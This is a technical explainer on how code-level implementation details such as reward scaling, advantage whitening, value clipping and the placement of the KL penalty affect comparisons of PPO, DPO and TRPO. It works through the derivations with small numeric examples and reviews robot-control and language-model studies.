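# Implementation details in comparisons of PPO, DPO and other methods for training on human preferences

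## What are PPO and DPO, and what counts as an implementation detail?

Developers usually adjust a language model to human preferences late in its training. People compare pairs of responses, and further training makes the kind they preferred more likely. The two best-known methods for this step are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses from the model, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score well. DPO fits the model directly to the recorded comparisons, with no sampling or scoring during training. Research papers compare the two by name, but neither name fully specifies what a program has to compute.

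An experiment in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) shows that implementation details can determine whether PPO improves a model or makes it worse. Xu, Fu and colleagues trained CodeLlama-34B, a code-writing model, on APPS, a benchmark of programming problems, and allowed it five attempts per problem. Before PPO, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems. After a baseline version of PPO, it solved 18.0%. After PPO with three changes (a rescaled learning signal, a larger batch, and a reference model slowly updated toward the model being trained), it solved 44.4%.

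### From comparisons to an objective

PPO and DPO grew out of the same procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pretrained model learns to imitate example responses. The SFT model then produces two responses to each of many prompts, and a person marks the better one. For a prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ form a preference pair.

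A reward model turns these pairs into a scoring rule. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer that gives a single number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the scores to the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

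Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

If both responses get the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the scale, and implementers have to decide whether to shift or rescale the scores before using them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier RLHF work shifted them to average zero. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the scores unchanged. It noted that reward models trained under different settings can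 have very different output ranges, but found its own PPO runs quite robust to this.

The last stage trains the policy, which is the model itself seen as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta$ over responses. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses the policy generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and grows as those probabilities diverge. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.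 A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

### How PPO pursues the objective

PPO treats each token of a response (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action. The reward model scores only whole responses, so the program has to spread the objective over the tokens. In the version that Ivison and colleagues describe, every token pays its own share of the KL penalty and the last token also receives the score:

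$$r_t = -\beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big) + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A second network, the value function or critic, looks at the prompt and the tokens so far (the state $s_t$) and predicts the reward still to come, $V(s_t)$. Its job is to give PPO something to compare each outcome with. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better things went after token $t$ than the value function had predicted. PPO programs usually compute it by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as

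$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Each $\delta_t$ is a one-step prediction error. The discount factor $\gamma$ is almost always 1 for language models. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much later errors affect the advantage estimates of earlier tokens. At $\lambda = 0$, a token's estimate uses only the error at its own step, so it relies heavily on the value function being accurate. At $\lambda = 1$, the estimate also includes the errors at all later steps, which makes it noisier.

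The update itself uses the ratio $\rho_t$ between the token's probability under the current policy and its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the version of the policy that sampled the response:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

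The sampling policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ changes with every batch, whereas the reference model normally stays fixed for the whole run. The two are easy to confuse. In their appendix, Ivison and colleagues write the ratio with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the denominator, where Lambert and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both have $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. Implementing the appendix formula as printed would produce a different algorithm.

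Suppose a response has three tokens, and their log-probabilities under the policy minus those under the reference model are 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0. Let $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, and let the reward model's score be 1.0. The token rewards are then −0.05, 0.02 and −0.10 + 1.0 = 0.90. The second token gets a small bonus because it is less probable under the policy than under the reference model. A single token's contribution to the KL divergence can be negative, even though the divergence itself never is.

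Now let the value function predict 0.50 before the first token, 0.60 before the second and 0.40 before the third. The prediction errors are:

- first token: −0.05 + 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.05
- second token: 0.02 + 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.18
- third token: 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, since nothing follows it

GAE computes the advantages backwards from the last token. The third advantage is 0.50, the second is −0.18 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.295, and the first is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.295 ≈ 0.330. All three are positive, so PPO raises the probability of all three tokens. With $\lambda = 0$, the second token's advantage would have been −0.18, and PPO would have lowered its probability. A separate squared-error loss moves the value function's predictions towards the sum of the rewards from each position onwards, which is 0.87, 0.92 and 0.90 here.

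Suppose next that $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and that, after several gradient steps on the same batch, the ratios are 1.1, 0.7 and 1.3. The first token contributes 1.1 × 0.330 = 0.363. For the third, the minimum is the clipped term, 1.2 × 0.50 = 0.60, rather than 1.3 × 0.50 = 0.65. The clipped term doesn't depend on the policy, so its gradient is zero. The second token's ratio is also out of range, but its probability has fallen even though its advantage is positive. The minimum is therefore the unclipped term, 0.7 × 0.295 ≈ 0.207, and the gradient still pushes the probability back up. Clipping removes a token's gradient only when its ratio has moved out of range in the direction that its advantage favors.

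Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later variant of PPO, needs no value function because it samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group average. The original version of GRPO also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

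### How DPO gets there without sampling

Rafailov and colleagues started from the same objective and found a way to remove the reward model from it. Their derivation takes four steps.

First, for any given reward, the policy that maximizes the objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy has this form because the objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the right-hand side, and that divergence is smallest when the two are equal. The formula is of little direct use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response.

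Second, taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Third, this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. That formula contains only the difference between the scores of two responses to one prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so the troublesome term cancels. Fourth, the policy in training takes the place of $\pi^*$, and the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the policy:

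$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The log-ratio $h_\theta$ measures how much training has raised or lowered a response's log-probability relative to the reference model. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference inside the sigmoid is 0.3, the implied probability of the human's choice is 0.57, and the loss is 0.55. To raise that probability to 0.9, the gap between the two log-ratios would have to grow from 3 to about 22, or to about 220 with $\beta = 0.01$. In their comparisons of DPO with PPO, Xu and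 colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for DPO, and Ivison and colleagues set it to 0.01.

The derivation shows that the two methods aim at the same optimum, but they may still reach different policies after a finite amount of training on a finite set of comparisons. PPO is online, meaning that it trains on responses the current policy has just produced. DPO in its basic form is offline, so it trains without new responses from the policy as it changes. DPO also takes far less computing time. Ivison and colleagues needed about three days to train a 13-billion-parameter model with PPO, plus ten hours for the reward model, and nine hours to train one with DPO.

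### Loss, hyperparameter or code-level detail

The formulas leave many decisions to the programmer. The choices in an implementation fall roughly into three kinds. The published loss is the formula that defines a paper's method, such as PPO's clipped minimum. Hyperparameters are the settings a paper reports for its runs, such as $\beta$, $\lambda$, $\varepsilon$, the learning rate and the batch size. Code-level details change what the program computes, but the published description of the algorithm omits or barely mentions them.

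The starting weights of the value function are a code-level detail. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, many systems start it from the SFT model. Ivison and colleagues started theirs from the reward model, and Lambert warns that the choice can greatly affect performance. Whitening is another code-level detail. It rescales a batch of numbers to unit variance and often subtracts their mean as well. In the three-token example, the advantages average 0.375. If the batch held only that response, subtracting the mean would make 0.330 and 0.295 negative, and PPO would discourage two tokens that it would otherwise encourage. Real batches hold many responses, so the effect is rarely this strong, but subtracting the mean can still change the sign of individual advantages.

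Ivison and colleagues compared their PPO program with several other open ones on eight such choices, including reward whitening, value-function initialization and the treatment of responses cut off at the length limit. The only choice common to all the programs was to whiten the advantages. "PPO" in a results table can therefore refer to any of several related implementations.

The three kinds overlap. For example, the placement of the KL penalty can differ in the published loss, yet be mistaken for a coding choice. PPO programs traditionally subtract the penalty from the reward, while the standard GRPO formula has it as a separate term in the loss. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats subtracting it from the reward as "merely an implementation detail", on the grounds that the penalty separates out again if the advantage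 is linear in the reward. Whitening the advantages breaks that linearity, because it divides them by a standard deviation that depends partly on the penalty.

A hyperparameter can also switch off part of the loss. On the first gradient step after sampling, the current policy and the sampling policy are the same, so every ratio is 1 and there is nothing to clip. Ivison and colleagues sampled 64 responses at a time and took one step on all 64, so their listed clipping range of 0.2 can't have affected the update. Xu and colleagues, who also call their method PPO, split 512 samples into four smaller batches and updated on each in turn, so clipping could take effect from the second step onwards.

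Code-level details sometimes become part of the formula. Many programs average the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so a token has a weight of 1/3 in a three-token response and 1/300 in a 300-token response. Lambert includes this averaging in his per-token formula for PPO, but notes that it comes from common practice, not the formal derivation. A similar change to DPO is part of a separately named method, Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, among other modifications.

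A code-level detail isn't necessarily a bug, meaning code that computes something its author didn't intend, and bugs can be hard to spot. For example, responses in a batch differ in length, so programs pad the shorter ones with dummy tokens. The padding positions can carry KL penalties, which Lambert's sample code for PPO sets to zero before it adds up the rewards. Omitting that line would be a bug, because the penalties on padding would count against the real tokens.

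*Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) documents a stranger-looking case in an appendix. Its training program computes the group mean and standard deviation at each token position with padding included, and removes the padding only afterwards. Suppose three of four responses have ended by some position, the fourth has a reward of 1 there, and padding counts as zero. The mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the remaining token gets an advantage of 1.5. Without the padding, that token's reward would be the only one in the group and would equal the mean, so its advantage would be zero. Because the appendix gives the formula and the order of operations, another researcher can reproduce the calculation or test the alternative. Otherwise, a researcher would have had to find this detail in the code and guess whether it was intentional.

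## Did PPO beat its predecessor because of its algorithm or its code?

Much of the evidence that code-level details matter comes from teaching simulated robots to move, a simpler problem than language. The tasks run in a physics simulator called MuJoCo, where the policy controls a body such as the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, HalfCheetah or Humanoid. At every time step, the policy takes in the positions and speeds of the body's parts, outputs a force for each joint, and receives a reward, mostly for moving forward. The score is the total reward over an episode.

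PPO's predecessor was trust region policy optimization (TRPO). Like PPO, TRPO maximizes the product of probability ratio and advantage, but it sets a hard limit on the average KL divergence between the policy before an update and the policy after it. It finds the direction of each step with a compute-intensive second-order method, conjugate gradients, and then searches along that direction for a step that stays within the limit. The limit applies between successive versions of the policy, so it is separate from the KL penalty toward a reference model.

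### One algorithm in three codebases

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran TRPO from three public codebases: the original code, the rllab library and OpenAI's Baselines. They averaged each result over five runs with different seeds, after two million simulation steps. With the default network, the three versions scored 1,939, 834 and 205 respectively on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot. On Hopper, another simulated robot, they scored 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828, so Baselines came last on HalfCheetah but first on Hopper.

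PPO, also from Baselines, scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah, more than ten times the score of the Baselines TRPO. It beat the original TRPO code by only 262 points, with standard errors of 323 and 140. In a wider comparison on four robots, Henderson and colleagues found that TRPO scored higher than PPO on average on Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer, and lower on HalfCheetah.

Some of the spread in scores across codebases may come from known differences rather than hidden details. According to the supplement, rllab's TRPO offered only a linear value function, and one comparison used batches of 20,000 samples for two of the codebases, against a default of 5,000.

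Chance could also make one algorithm look better than another. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and divided the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. If one group had been labeled as a new method, a paper could have reported a significant improvement. Of the seven papers whose number of runs they list, only the PPO paper used more than five, with a range of three to nine. Two others reported only their best few runs.

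### Nine details in OpenAI's PPO code

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, tried to find out where PPO's advantage over TRPO came from. Researchers widely credited the clipped objective. The Baselines code for PPO, however, contained nine further details that the PPO paper omitted or barely described, and that the TRPO programs used for comparison lacked:

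- For observations, the code rescales each one to zero mean and unit variance, then clips it to a range such as −10 to 10.
- For rewards, it divides by a running standard deviation, then clips the result to a similar range.
- In the networks, it uses orthogonal starting weights with a different scale for each layer, and hyperbolic tangent activations between layers.
- During updates, it limits how far the value function's predictions can move (value clipping), lowers the learning rate over the course of training on some tasks (annealing), and shrinks any gradient whose overall norm exceeds 0.5.

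Whitening the advantages isn't on the list.

Engstrom and colleagues had the computing budget to test four of the nine implementation details in every combination: value clipping, reward scaling, initialization and annealing. Each can be on or off, which makes 2⁴ = 16 versions of PPO. They trained every version on Humanoid and on Walker2d with a grid of learning rates and five seeds per rate, and kept the best rate for each version. That left 80 trained agents per robot. For each detail, they could compare the 40 agents that had it with the 40 that didn't.

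Tuning the learning rate separately for each version makes the test fairer, because a rate tuned with a detail switched on could disadvantage the version without it. Reward scaling, annealing and initialization each shifted the distribution of rewards markedly, and PPO needed all three to reach the highest rewards in the experiment. Engstrom and colleagues don't include value clipping among the details that mattered. They present the results as histograms, so there is no single effect size for each detail.

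### Changing the algorithm and the code separately

To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the implementation details, Engstrom and colleagues built two hybrids. PPO-M (for "minimal") uses PPO's clipped objective without the details, and TRPO+ adds them to TRPO's update step. Together with ordinary PPO and TRPO, the hybrids allow each algorithm to be compared with and without the details. Each average is taken over at least 80 agents, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

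| Robot | TRPO | TRPO+ (details added) | PPO-M (details removed) | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 [2,709–2,873] | 3,050 [2,976–3,126] | 2,735 [2,602–2,866] | 3,292 [3,157–3,426] |
| Hopper | 2,043 [1,948–2,136] | 2,466 [2,381–2,549] | 2,142 [2,008–2,279] | 2,513 [2,391–2,632] |
| Humanoid | 586 [576–596] | 1,030 [979–1,083] | 674 [656–695] | 806 [785–827] |

The paper condenses the table into two measures. The algorithm measure is the larger of two gaps between PPO and TRPO, one with the details in both and one with the details in neither. The code measure is the larger of the two score changes from adding the details, one for PPO and one for TRPO. On Walker2d, PPO is 3,292 − 3,050 = 242 points ahead with the details and 56 behind without them, so the algorithm measure is 242. The details add 557 points to PPO and 259 to TRPO, so the code measure is 557. The same arithmetic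 gives 99 for the algorithm and 423 for the code on Hopper (the paper prints 421), and 224 and 444 on Humanoid.

Engstrom and colleagues call these measures averages, but their formulas take the largest difference and ignore its sign. Averaging the signed differences makes the contrast sharper. Moving from TRPO's step to PPO's then changes the score by +93 points on Walker2d, +73 on Hopper and −68 on Humanoid, while adding the implementation details raises it by 408, 397 and 288.

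It is harder to say how much of PPO's lead comes from the code. On Walker2d, PPO scores 501 points higher than TRPO. Adding the implementation details to TRPO closes 259 points of that gap, about half, while removing them from PPO closes all of it and leaves PPO-M slightly behind TRPO. The two results differ because the details help PPO more than TRPO on this robot. The results are closer on Hopper, where adding the details closes 423 points of a 470-point gap and removing them closes 371. The paper's claim that the details produced most of PPO's gain is therefore well supported for Hopper but less certain for Walker2d.

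On Humanoid, TRPO+, the older algorithm with PPO's implementation details, scores 1,030 to PPO's 806. This 224-point margin is larger than the 132 points that PPO gains from those details. But Engstrom and colleagues searched over configurations of the details for TRPO+, whereas PPO kept the Baselines configuration. TRPO+ also had a schedule for its KL limit, and its final Humanoid settings included a $\lambda$ of 0.85 for advantage estimation, compared with 0.95 for PPO and plain TRPO. The differences attributed to code in the table therefore include some ordinary tuning.

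They also conclude that the core algorithm doesn't seem to have a significant impact once the code is the same. But the intervals for PPO and TRPO don't overlap in three of their six comparisons (Walker2d with the details, and Humanoid with and without them), which suggests that the algorithm did matter. Its effect was smaller than the code's, and which algorithm scored higher on Humanoid depended on whether the details were present.

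Treating these details as part of PPO can mislead in a comparison of methods, because most of them work equally well with other algorithms, as TRPO+ demonstrates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes from such studies that the implementation is part of the algorithm, which is sensible advice for anyone who wants a working program.

### PPO without clipping

Engstrom and colleagues also tested a version of PPO without clipping, PPO-NoClip, which scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. It beat PPO-M, which has clipping, on all three robots, so the implementation details raised scores more than the mechanism that supposedly defines PPO. Compared with full PPO, it did about as well on Humanoid, slightly worse on Hopper and 13% worse on Walker2d. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that PPO performs "indistinguishably" without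 clipping, which overlooks the Walker2d result.

Clipping doesn't keep the ratio of new to old probability within its limits, partly because it can't affect the first gradient step after sampling, when every ratio is still 1. Suppose an action has a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, and the clipping range is 0.2. The upper limit is then a probability of 0.12, but the first step could raise it to 0.15. On the second step the ratio is 1.5, so the action's own gradient is zero. Its probability gets no further increase from that gradient, but clipping doesn't lower it to 0.12 either. Updates for other actions can still change it, because all actions share one network.

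The size of the first step depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the steepness of the objective. In the Humanoid runs, the largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the clipping limit, though the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed within TRPO's bound of 0.07. In full PPO, this divergence peaked about halfway through training and then fell, while in PPO-M, which lacks the implementation details, it trended upward. Details that look auxiliary had therefore changed how far the policy moved per update, which clipping is meant to control.

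Henderson and colleagues had found a more extreme case. When they enlarged PPO's policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300 without changing the other settings, the KL divergence of its updates was on average 33.5 times higher, and the score on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61. *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper* (2026) states more generally that clipping cuts off large ratios but does not bound the KL divergence.

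PPO-NoClip probably worked because something other than clipping kept its steps small. Its tuned learning rate for the policy was 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's, and Engstrom and colleagues had also searched for the best configuration of the code-level details to go with it. Removing clipping without retuning can give a different result. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) tests this on an image generator, leaving the training configuration unchanged. On all three tasks, PPO without clipping improved at first, then became less stable and ended with lower rewards. Careful tuning may therefore be able to replace clipping, but clipping may still be useful to someone who hasn't done that tuning. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes the benefits of clipping as "not well understood theoretically".

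### 250,000 agents

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues covered far more choices in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), whose 2021 conference version is titled *What Matters for On-Policy Deep Actor-Critic Methods?* They wrote a single program with more than 50 choices as settings. It performed about as well as the published PPO when they set it up like OpenAI's code. They used it to train over 250,000 agents on five robots: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and the four-legged Ant.

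Setting every choice at random produced agents that learned almost nothing. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore sorted the choices into eight groups, such as network architecture or advantage estimation, and randomized one group at a time, keeping everything else at a good default. They included the learning rate in every group because they expected it to interact with many other choices. For each group, they typically tested 2,000 or 4,000 random combinations per robot, running each with three seeds. They judged a setting by the 95th percentile of the scores of all combinations that contained it, which is roughly the score a researcher could expect from the best of 20 random tries.

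The initial policy had a surprisingly large effect. Making the initial weights of its last layer smaller, so that the first actions hardly depended on the observation, raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. The general initialization scheme made little difference, except that two options performed poorly. Engstrom and colleagues had switched the scheme and the scale of the layers on and off together, so their ablation couldn't separate the effects of the two. Normalizing the observations was crucial on every robot except Hopper.

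Andrychowicz and colleagues found that value clipping hurt performance at every threshold they tried. This conflicts with OpenAI's code, which uses value clipping, but doesn't really conflict with Engstrom and colleagues, who hadn't found it important either. Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that normalizing the advantages within each minibatch changed little. Engstrom and colleagues hadn't tested this, so the result conflicts with common practice rather than with their findings. Minibatch normalization was the only choice shared by all the PPO programs in Ivison and colleagues' comparison.

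Two studies disagree about how much learning-rate decay matters. Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO needed it to reach its highest rewards on Humanoid and Walker2d. Andrychowicz and colleagues found very small gains on most robots and a 15% gain on Ant, and called it "of secondary importance". The survey for economists nevertheless credits Andrychowicz and colleagues with finding that orthogonal initialization and learning-rate annealing were among the three choices that explained most of the variance.

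The two teams measured success differently, which could account for some of this. Engstrom and colleagues compared final rewards, while Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged scores from evaluations spread over the whole run, which favors agents that learn quickly. A lower learning rate near the end may help a policy settle, but a benefit confined to the last fifth of training would add only a fifth of its size to that average. Neither team tested this explanation.

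Interactions between details could explain other differences between the studies. On Walker2d, Engstrom and colleagues found that reward scaling, which indirectly rescales the value function's targets, helped. Andrychowicz and colleagues found in their larger study that normalizing the targets directly did significant harm. They suggest this may be because they had switched value clipping off for that experiment.

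The effect of reward scaling may depend on whether value clipping is on. In OpenAI's code, value clipping discourages the value function's predictions from moving more than 0.2 in one round of updates, whatever the scale of the rewards. Suppose the first predictions are 100 points too low. At 0.2 per round, the value function needs about 500 rounds to catch up, but a run of one million steps with 2,048 steps per round has only 488. If the code divides all rewards by 100, the error shrinks to 1 point and disappears in about five rounds, so reward scaling would seem essential. Without value clipping, the value function could catch up without scaling, and scaling might do nothing or even some harm. Half the versions in Engstrom and colleagues' ablation had value clipping on, so their results for reward scaling average over both situations.

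The larger study also limits what one can conclude from PPO-NoClip. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared six objectives for the policy, and PPO's did best on four of the five robots and was among the best on the fifth. The plain policy gradient, which does nothing to keep the new policy near the old one, did worse on all five, even though they varied its learning rate too. They attribute this to the reuse of data, because the samples no longer come from the current policy after the first update. Some restraint on the updates therefore seems necessary when a program goes over its samples several times, even if clipping isn't the only way to provide it.

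### Later checks

The most direct recent confirmation comes from *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025), in which Hundal, Xiao and colleagues trained PPO on 56 Atari games using five popular implementations with matching hyperparameters. They ran each implementation five times per game. Half of all runs with Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL beat a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of runs with RLlib and Tianshou. Hundal and colleagues suspected critical bugs in those two but focused on explaining differences among the other three.

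Those three performed about equally overall but differed significantly in nine games. With 56 tests at the 5% level, about three such differences would be likely by chance, but some were far too large for that. On Atlantis, Baselines averaged 2.09 million points, while the other two averaged 0.88 and 0.95 million. This gap came from the game library, not PPO. Baselines used an older library that let episodes run past the newer library's cap of 108,000 frames. With the same cap, its average on Atlantis fell to 0.85 million, and the differences in three of the nine games were no longer significant. Hundal and colleagues also tested two discrepancies in how the programs handled gradients, but neither explained the remaining differences.

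Hundal and colleagues then repeated a published study of DDPG, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a different implementation. The original study had recommended a network size, a reward scale and a batch size for HalfCheetah, but only the recommended batch size was still clearly the best. They also searched the literature and found 23 papers that had treated implementations of the same algorithm as interchangeable.

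Algorithms can still perform differently when their implementation details match. Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, compared TRPO with a variant of PPO on the problem of drawing samples from a given probability distribution, for example over molecules. Both methods used the same advantage estimation and value-function training, and the PPO variant still performed better. The variant includes a KL term that standard PPO lacks, and without that term PPO got worse as the number of passes over each batch increased. The result therefore supports the variant rather than PPO in general.

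The robot experiments also differ greatly from language-model training. Engstrom and colleagues' policies had two hidden layers of 64 units, or fewer than 6,000 weights on Walker2d, while the model that Ivison and colleagues trained had 13 billion. The robot policies started from random weights and received a reward at every step, whereas a language model starts from supervised fine-tuning and usually gets one score per response. Observation normalization and the initial distribution of actions, which had two of the largest effects, have no direct counterpart in a pretrained model that reads tokens. Reward scaling, value clipping, gradient clipping and learning-rate schedules do have counterparts, but researchers have to measure their effects on language models separately.

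## What do reward normalization, advantage normalization and value clipping do?

Many PPO programs for language models rescale the rewards or the advantages and limit how much the value function can change. The effect of each operation depends on where it comes in the calculation. Lambert's sample PPO code, for example, whitens the advantages but computes the value function's loss from the original returns (the sums of the rewards still to come). Whitening the advantages therefore doesn't change the value function's targets, whereas changing the rewards affects both the policy and the value function.

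### Scaling rewards before or after the KL penalty

Suppose a program divides each reward-model score by a constant $s$ and then subtracts the KL penalty. The objective becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{s} - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{s}\big(\mathbb{E}[r] - s\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big)$$

The factor $1/s$ in front of the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so the optimum is the same as with the original scores and a KL coefficient $s$ times as large. If the program instead subtracts the penalty first and then divides the total by $s$, it scales the score and the penalty equally, and the optimum doesn't change.

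Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally probable under the reference model, with scores of 0.3 and 0.1. At the optimum, the odds in favor of the higher-scoring response are $\exp(\text{score difference}/\beta)$.

| Setting | Score difference | Effective β | Probability of the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.2 | 0.1 | 88% |
| Scores halved before the penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 73% |
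| β doubled instead | 0.2 | 0.2 | 73% |
| Total halved after the penalty | 0.1 | 0.05 | 88% |

Two papers that both report a β of 0.05 may thus apply penalties of different strength. Giving PPO and DPO the same β may not make them equivalent either, because DPO's derivation assumes scores on the Bradley-Terry scale. If a PPO program halves those scores and uses a β of 0.05, its optimum corresponds to DPO with a β of 0.1.

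OpenAI's original RLHF code, from 2019, rescales the scores before applying the penalty. According to the ICLR blog post *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the code samples responses from the pretrained model, measures the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and chooses a multiplier and an offset that give the scores mean 0 and variance 1. If the scores had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the multiplier would be 0.5 and the offset −1.5, so a score of 5 would become 1. A β of 0.15, the code's starting value on two of its tasks, would then have the same effect as a β of 0.3 with the original scores.

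The offset normally has no effect on the optimum, because every response receives it once. It matters when some scores don't come from the reward model. The OpenAI code replaced the score with −1 if a response had no period between its 16th and 24th tokens. On the normalized scale, −1 is one standard deviation below the pretrained model's average. If the reward model's scores had averaged −5, a score of −1 would have been 4 points above average and would have rewarded responses for breaking the rule.

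The word "normalization" is ambiguous. Lambert uses it for mapping rewards into the range from 0 to 1, and uses "whitening" for giving them zero mean and unit variance. In the OpenAI code, "reward normalization" means whitening.

By contrast, dividing the total reward after applying the penalty keeps returns at a size that the value function can learn quickly and that suits the learning rate. In the robot-control code that Engstrom and colleagues studied, the divisor is a running standard deviation that changes during training, so the same outcome can earn different rewards early and late in a run.

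### Reward whitening and response length

Reward whitening normalizes the rewards of individual tokens after the KL penalties have been added. Its full form subtracts the mean $m$ of all token rewards in a batch and divides by their standard deviation $s$. The division preserves the balance between score and penalty, but the subtraction changes the incentive for length because it applies to every token. If the mean is 0.01, the subtraction lowers the total reward of a 10-token response by 0.1 and that of a 100-token response by 1.0 (before the division). If the two responses have equal scores and total KL penalties, their total rewards now differ by 0.9, and PPO will favor the shorter one.

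Subtracting the mean can also favor longer responses. If the scores average zero, the mean token reward consists mostly of KL penalties and is negative, so subtracting it adds a bonus to every token.

OpenAI's code tries to avoid this shift by adding the mean back after the division, but it adds back the original mean rather than the rescaled one. The result is

$$r' = \frac{r-m}{s} + m = \frac{r - (1-s)\,m}{s}$$

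A shift of $(1-s)m$ per token remains. With $m = 0.01$ and $s = 0.25$, adding the mean back removes only a quarter of the original shift, so before the division the 10-token response still loses 0.075 and the 100-token response 0.75. If $s$ is greater than 1, adding the mean back overcorrects, and each token gains reward instead of losing it. Dividing by $s$ alone would avoid the problem.

In the original code, the leftover shift couldn't favor short or long responses. ICLR Blogposts explains that the program kept sampling until each response reached a fixed length, even after an end-of-text token. In the tasks with 24-token responses, the shift therefore added or subtracted the same total for every response. A programmer who copied the whitening function into a program with variable-length responses would bring back the length incentive.

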